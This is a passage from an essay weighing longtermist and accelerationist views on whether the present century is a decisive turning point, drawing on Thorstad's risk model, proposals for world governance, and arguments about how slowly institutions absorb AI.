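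Torres has good evidence that the two movements share goals. Both want a very large civilisation that spreads through space, uses far more energy, and may consist mostly of digital minds. Both also fear stagnation and would count a permanent halt as a disaster. Verdon calls stagnation "far more dangerous than growth", and Bostrom has written that never being able to transform human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

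Even if longtermists and accelerationists share a goal, they disagree widely about whether humanity gets a second attempt. According to Torres, longtermists think the way people build the first AGI could determine the fate of the universe. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero" and expects competition to correct mistakes.

Torres also argues that Andreessen is as worried about existential risks as longtermists are, but thinks the people slowing AI down are the greater risk. This goes beyond the evidence, since Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes. His remark that Americans can build reactors whenever they choose also suggests that he thinks they can still reverse the damage.

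People on both sides acknowledge much of the overlap. Verdon said in an interview that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things" but optimise for different things, and that AI's critics obsess over "fictitious stories" of doom. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction, joked that someone who supports e/acc for everything except a few catastrophic technologies is called a "doomer". Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, said he was e/acc about nearly everything except building human-level AI. None of them was replying to Torres, who quotes the remarks as evidence of kinship. But Bensinger and Shear make an exception for the technology that Verdon most wants to speed up.

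A longtermist can also reject the idea of a decisive century. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, called longtermism and the hinge claim very different views, though he thought many longtermists he knew would give the hinge claim a more than 30% chance of being true. Torres's critique therefore applies more to what members of the movement believe than to the doctrine itself.

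Talk of turning points seems to extend beyond these two movements. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, analyses one text each from MIRI, Andreessen, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded to study AI's present harms. It finds a "critical juncture logic" in all three, in which the future depends on a radical change of course. MIRI wants a worldwide off switch for AI, Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants communities to have the power to refuse harmful systems.

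By this loose standard, the critics resemble the people they criticise, but so does nearly anyone who wants a big change, because they say that things will go badly without it. A campaigner for safer roads may say that thousands will die unless the law changes, and still think that a later parliament could change it. Only MIRI's text, which warns of an irreversible loss of control, clearly claims that there will be no second chance.

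### Whether the danger ever passes

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that high risk makes the present decisive. The simplest model in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) gives every century the same value *v* and the same chance *r* of ending in extinction, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is then worth four centuries like ours if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

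In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is high or low, because survivors then face the next century's risk. If the risk instead stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, the future is worth about 6,400 centuries, and the same cut is worth 160. Almost all of that value comes from the later safety, which Thorstad thinks people have assumed more often than they have argued for.

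He also doubts that we could reduce the risk far in advance, and asks whether institutions founded today would really "stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence". Finnveden and his co-authors would answer that AGI could make this possible. But a longtermist who gives that answer is relying on technology that a tyrant could also use to preserve bad institutions.

Thorstad's model applies to fears of both permanent lock-in and permanent stagnation. If every century brought a 20% risk of extinction, a tyranny or a worldwide ban would last about five centuries on average, even if nobody ever rebelled. Either would need a much safer world to last for millions of years. Extinction is irreversible too, though, so a constant high risk would rule out long-lived regimes without giving humanity more chances to correct its mistakes.

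Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, try to supply the missing reason why existential risk would fall. Ord puts the risk at one in six this century. If it stayed that high every century, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years would be 84%. Jebari and Adler argue that global institutions will probably emerge and reduce the risk by preventing great-power wars, slowing arms races and helping countries cooperate. They draw on several theories of international relations, including Alexander Wendt's prediction of a world state within about 200 years.

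Jebari and Adler's solution is close to what Thiel fears. It could be anything from a voluntary union of states to a central government with a monopoly on force, and they consider these quite similar for preventing extinction. For preventing lock-in they are very different, because a country can leave a voluntary union. Jebari and Adler also discuss Daniel Deudney's design, in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use weapons of mass destruction. This might reduce the risk of war without giving one ruler control of the world, but it would have to withstand any member that gained a decisive lead in AI.

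### Institutions and the pace of change

Even if permanent states are possible, AI may change society too slowly for one to begin this century. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They reject "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics. Those critics focus on slowing the growth of AI's abilities as the main way to keep society safe.

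Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may discover drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. They want to know how to make testing faster and how to reform the institutions that require it. Their answer to stagnation is to improve the rules that obstruct progress, which assumes that people can still change them.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. Better agents could overturn that result, and the team plans to repeat the tests regularly. The distinction still matters for lock-in, because keeping a regime in power for a thousand years is an extremely open-ended task, and nobody can quickly check whether a plan for it works.

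*AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, argues that AGI doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If government still needed people, their ambitions and quarrels would persist, and a ruler couldn't remove the main causes of past coups.

Slow institutions would give people more time to notice a mistake, which weakens the claim that a lock-in could begin this century, but they don't make every mistake reversible. An army might adopt loyal AI long before hospitals or courts adapt to it, and institutions that delay a technology can also delay the repeal of a ban. A society can also pass the point of no return without any single year looking decisive, as happens in Jones's Empty Planet.
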